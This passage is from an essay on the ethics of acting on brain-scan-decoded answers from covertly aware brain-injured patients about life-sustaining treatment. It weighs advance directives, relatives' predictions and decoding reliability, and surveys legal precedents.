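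Timing also matters, because a patient's goals may change as he adapts. A man questioned two months after his accident may still be mourning his job and his marriage. That is a reason to delay irreversible choices where possible, but it doesn't justify ignoring him indefinitely. Some people never accept the life they have. Tony Nicklinson had been locked in for more than six years when he asked the High Court in London for the right to die, and he called his life "a living nightmare". Kevin Weller, also locked in, grieved for his old self but said he was happy and wanted to live as long as possible.

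A patient can appear to change his mind when he hasn't. At 90% accuracy, two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time even if his wish stays the same, so a single reversal is weak evidence of a new wish. Several consistent answers in March and several opposite ones in May would be much stronger evidence, and the doctor would then have to find out what had happened in between.

### When the answer contradicts a directive or a relative

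Some patients wrote down their wishes in an advance directive before they were hurt. Surrogates are generally supposed to follow the directive first. Without one, they should decide as the patient would have, and if they can't tell what that would be, they should act in the patient's best interests.

Suppose a woman's advance directive refuses life-sustaining treatment if she becomes severely disabled, and years later her decoded answers indicate that she wants treatment to continue. If she has the capacity to make this decision, her present wish replaces the directive. But probably nobody will be able to tell whether she has capacity, which makes the case harder.

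The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave an influential argument for following the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes a life good. He argued that someone who can no longer form critical interests cannot revise her old ones either, so others respect her autonomy by following the decisions she made while she still had that ability. He called this precedent autonomy.

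Graham replies in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* that covertly aware patients may differ from people with advanced dementia, the usual example. They may still have a sense of their lives as a whole, and may have come to value different things, even if they lack the capacity to make a medical decision. He points to a patient whose brain responded to a suspenseful film much as healthy people's brains did. Following a plot involves tracking past and future events and other people's beliefs.

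This makes it unsafe to assume that the old values still hold, though it doesn't show that they have changed. A man can follow a thriller and still hate living in a nursing home, just as he always said he would. Graham concludes that surrogates should give more weight to how the patient is likely to experience life now and in the future, which at least directs their attention to things they can find out about and improve.

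The appropriate response also depends on how the answers conflict with the patient's directive. If the patient refused treatment in the directive but the answers indicate a wish for it, continuing for a few weeks leaves time to repeat the questions, though it may prolong suffering if the answers are wrong. In the opposite case, stopping treatment leaves no time to repeat them. A doctor could therefore reasonably continue treatment based on answers that are far too unreliable to justify stopping it.

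Most conflicts would involve a relative's account of the patient's wishes rather than an advance directive, because only 25–30% of people have a directive and younger people are less likely to. Graham describes an invented patient, Frieda, whose husband thinks she wouldn't want to live with a severe disability because of how she had talked about her grandmother's last years. Her parents and sister think she could find such a life acceptable, and both sides may be remembering her accurately.

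Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would want. In studies that compared people's own choices in hypothetical situations with their surrogates' predictions, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Suppose a sister predicts that her brother would refuse resuscitation, but a single decoded answer says that he wants it. If the 68% figure applies to her prediction, there was a 32% chance before he answered that he wanted resuscitation. If the decoding is 90% accurate, his answer raises that chance to 81%. If it is 70% accurate, the chance rises only to 52%, so he is about as likely to want resuscitation as to refuse it.

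The calculation assumes that he understood the question, which the sister may doubt. But it shows that a relative's account isn't a safe standard for judging a decoded answer. If doctors accept the answer only when it matches what the family expected, they learn nothing by asking him.

Before anyone knows how a patient will answer, his family can also help by recording what he cared about. *The Role of Life History Questionnaires in Defining Individualised Goals of Care* reports a pilot study of such questionnaires for patients with cognitive motor dissociation. A surprising answer would then be a reason to ask more questions about whether he still holds a particular belief or dreads a particular thing.

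### Whether anyone has acted on such an answer

There seems to be no published case in which an answer decoded from brain activity influenced whether a patient's life-sustaining treatment continued. When Weijer and colleagues wrote about such questions, at least three patients had communicated through brain scans, but they discussed asking about resuscitation only as a hypothetical. Six years later, Graham still described a system in which surrogates decided, and added that families in this research had seldom withdrawn treatment. In 2024, Schiff and colleagues argued that these patients have a right to take part in decisions about their care, but said that brain-computer interfaces had no clinical applications for them yet.

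When the New York Times asked Fins in 2010 whether the new method could let a patient refuse treatment, he compared the method to "a very bad cell phone connection". He has since written that his first thought was of patients rejoining other people, not of a right to die.

One reason for the lack of cases is timing. In a study of Canadian trauma centres that Weijer and colleagues cite, 70% of deaths after serious brain injury followed a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and half of the deaths came within 72 hours of the injury. Most of the patients who have answered questions in scanners did so years after their injuries, when they no longer needed intensive care and their families had already made the most urgent decisions.

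Courts have had to decide about treatment without such answers. Jox (2013) summarised a review of 30 German court decisions, made between 1994 and 2010, about 17 patients with disorders of consciousness. The main question in every case was whether to give food and water artificially, and the courts always based their decisions on the patient's autonomy. Monti and colleagues did not publish the first patient's answers until 2010.

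The closest precedent is the bedside assessment of a woman who could barely respond after a severe head injury in a car accident at 22. In England and Wales in the 1990s, withdrawing tube feeding required an application to a court. Courts had granted a number of applications for patients who were clearly vegetative, but she was not. *Assessment after extremely severe head injury* describes how a second team observed her, interviewed staff, and gave her simple cognitive tests and yes-or-no questions. Like the first team, they found that she could understand and respond consistently. McMillan and Herbert (2000), in *Neuropsychological Assessment of a Potential "Euthanasia" Case*, followed her up and found that she had recovered further ten years after the accident.
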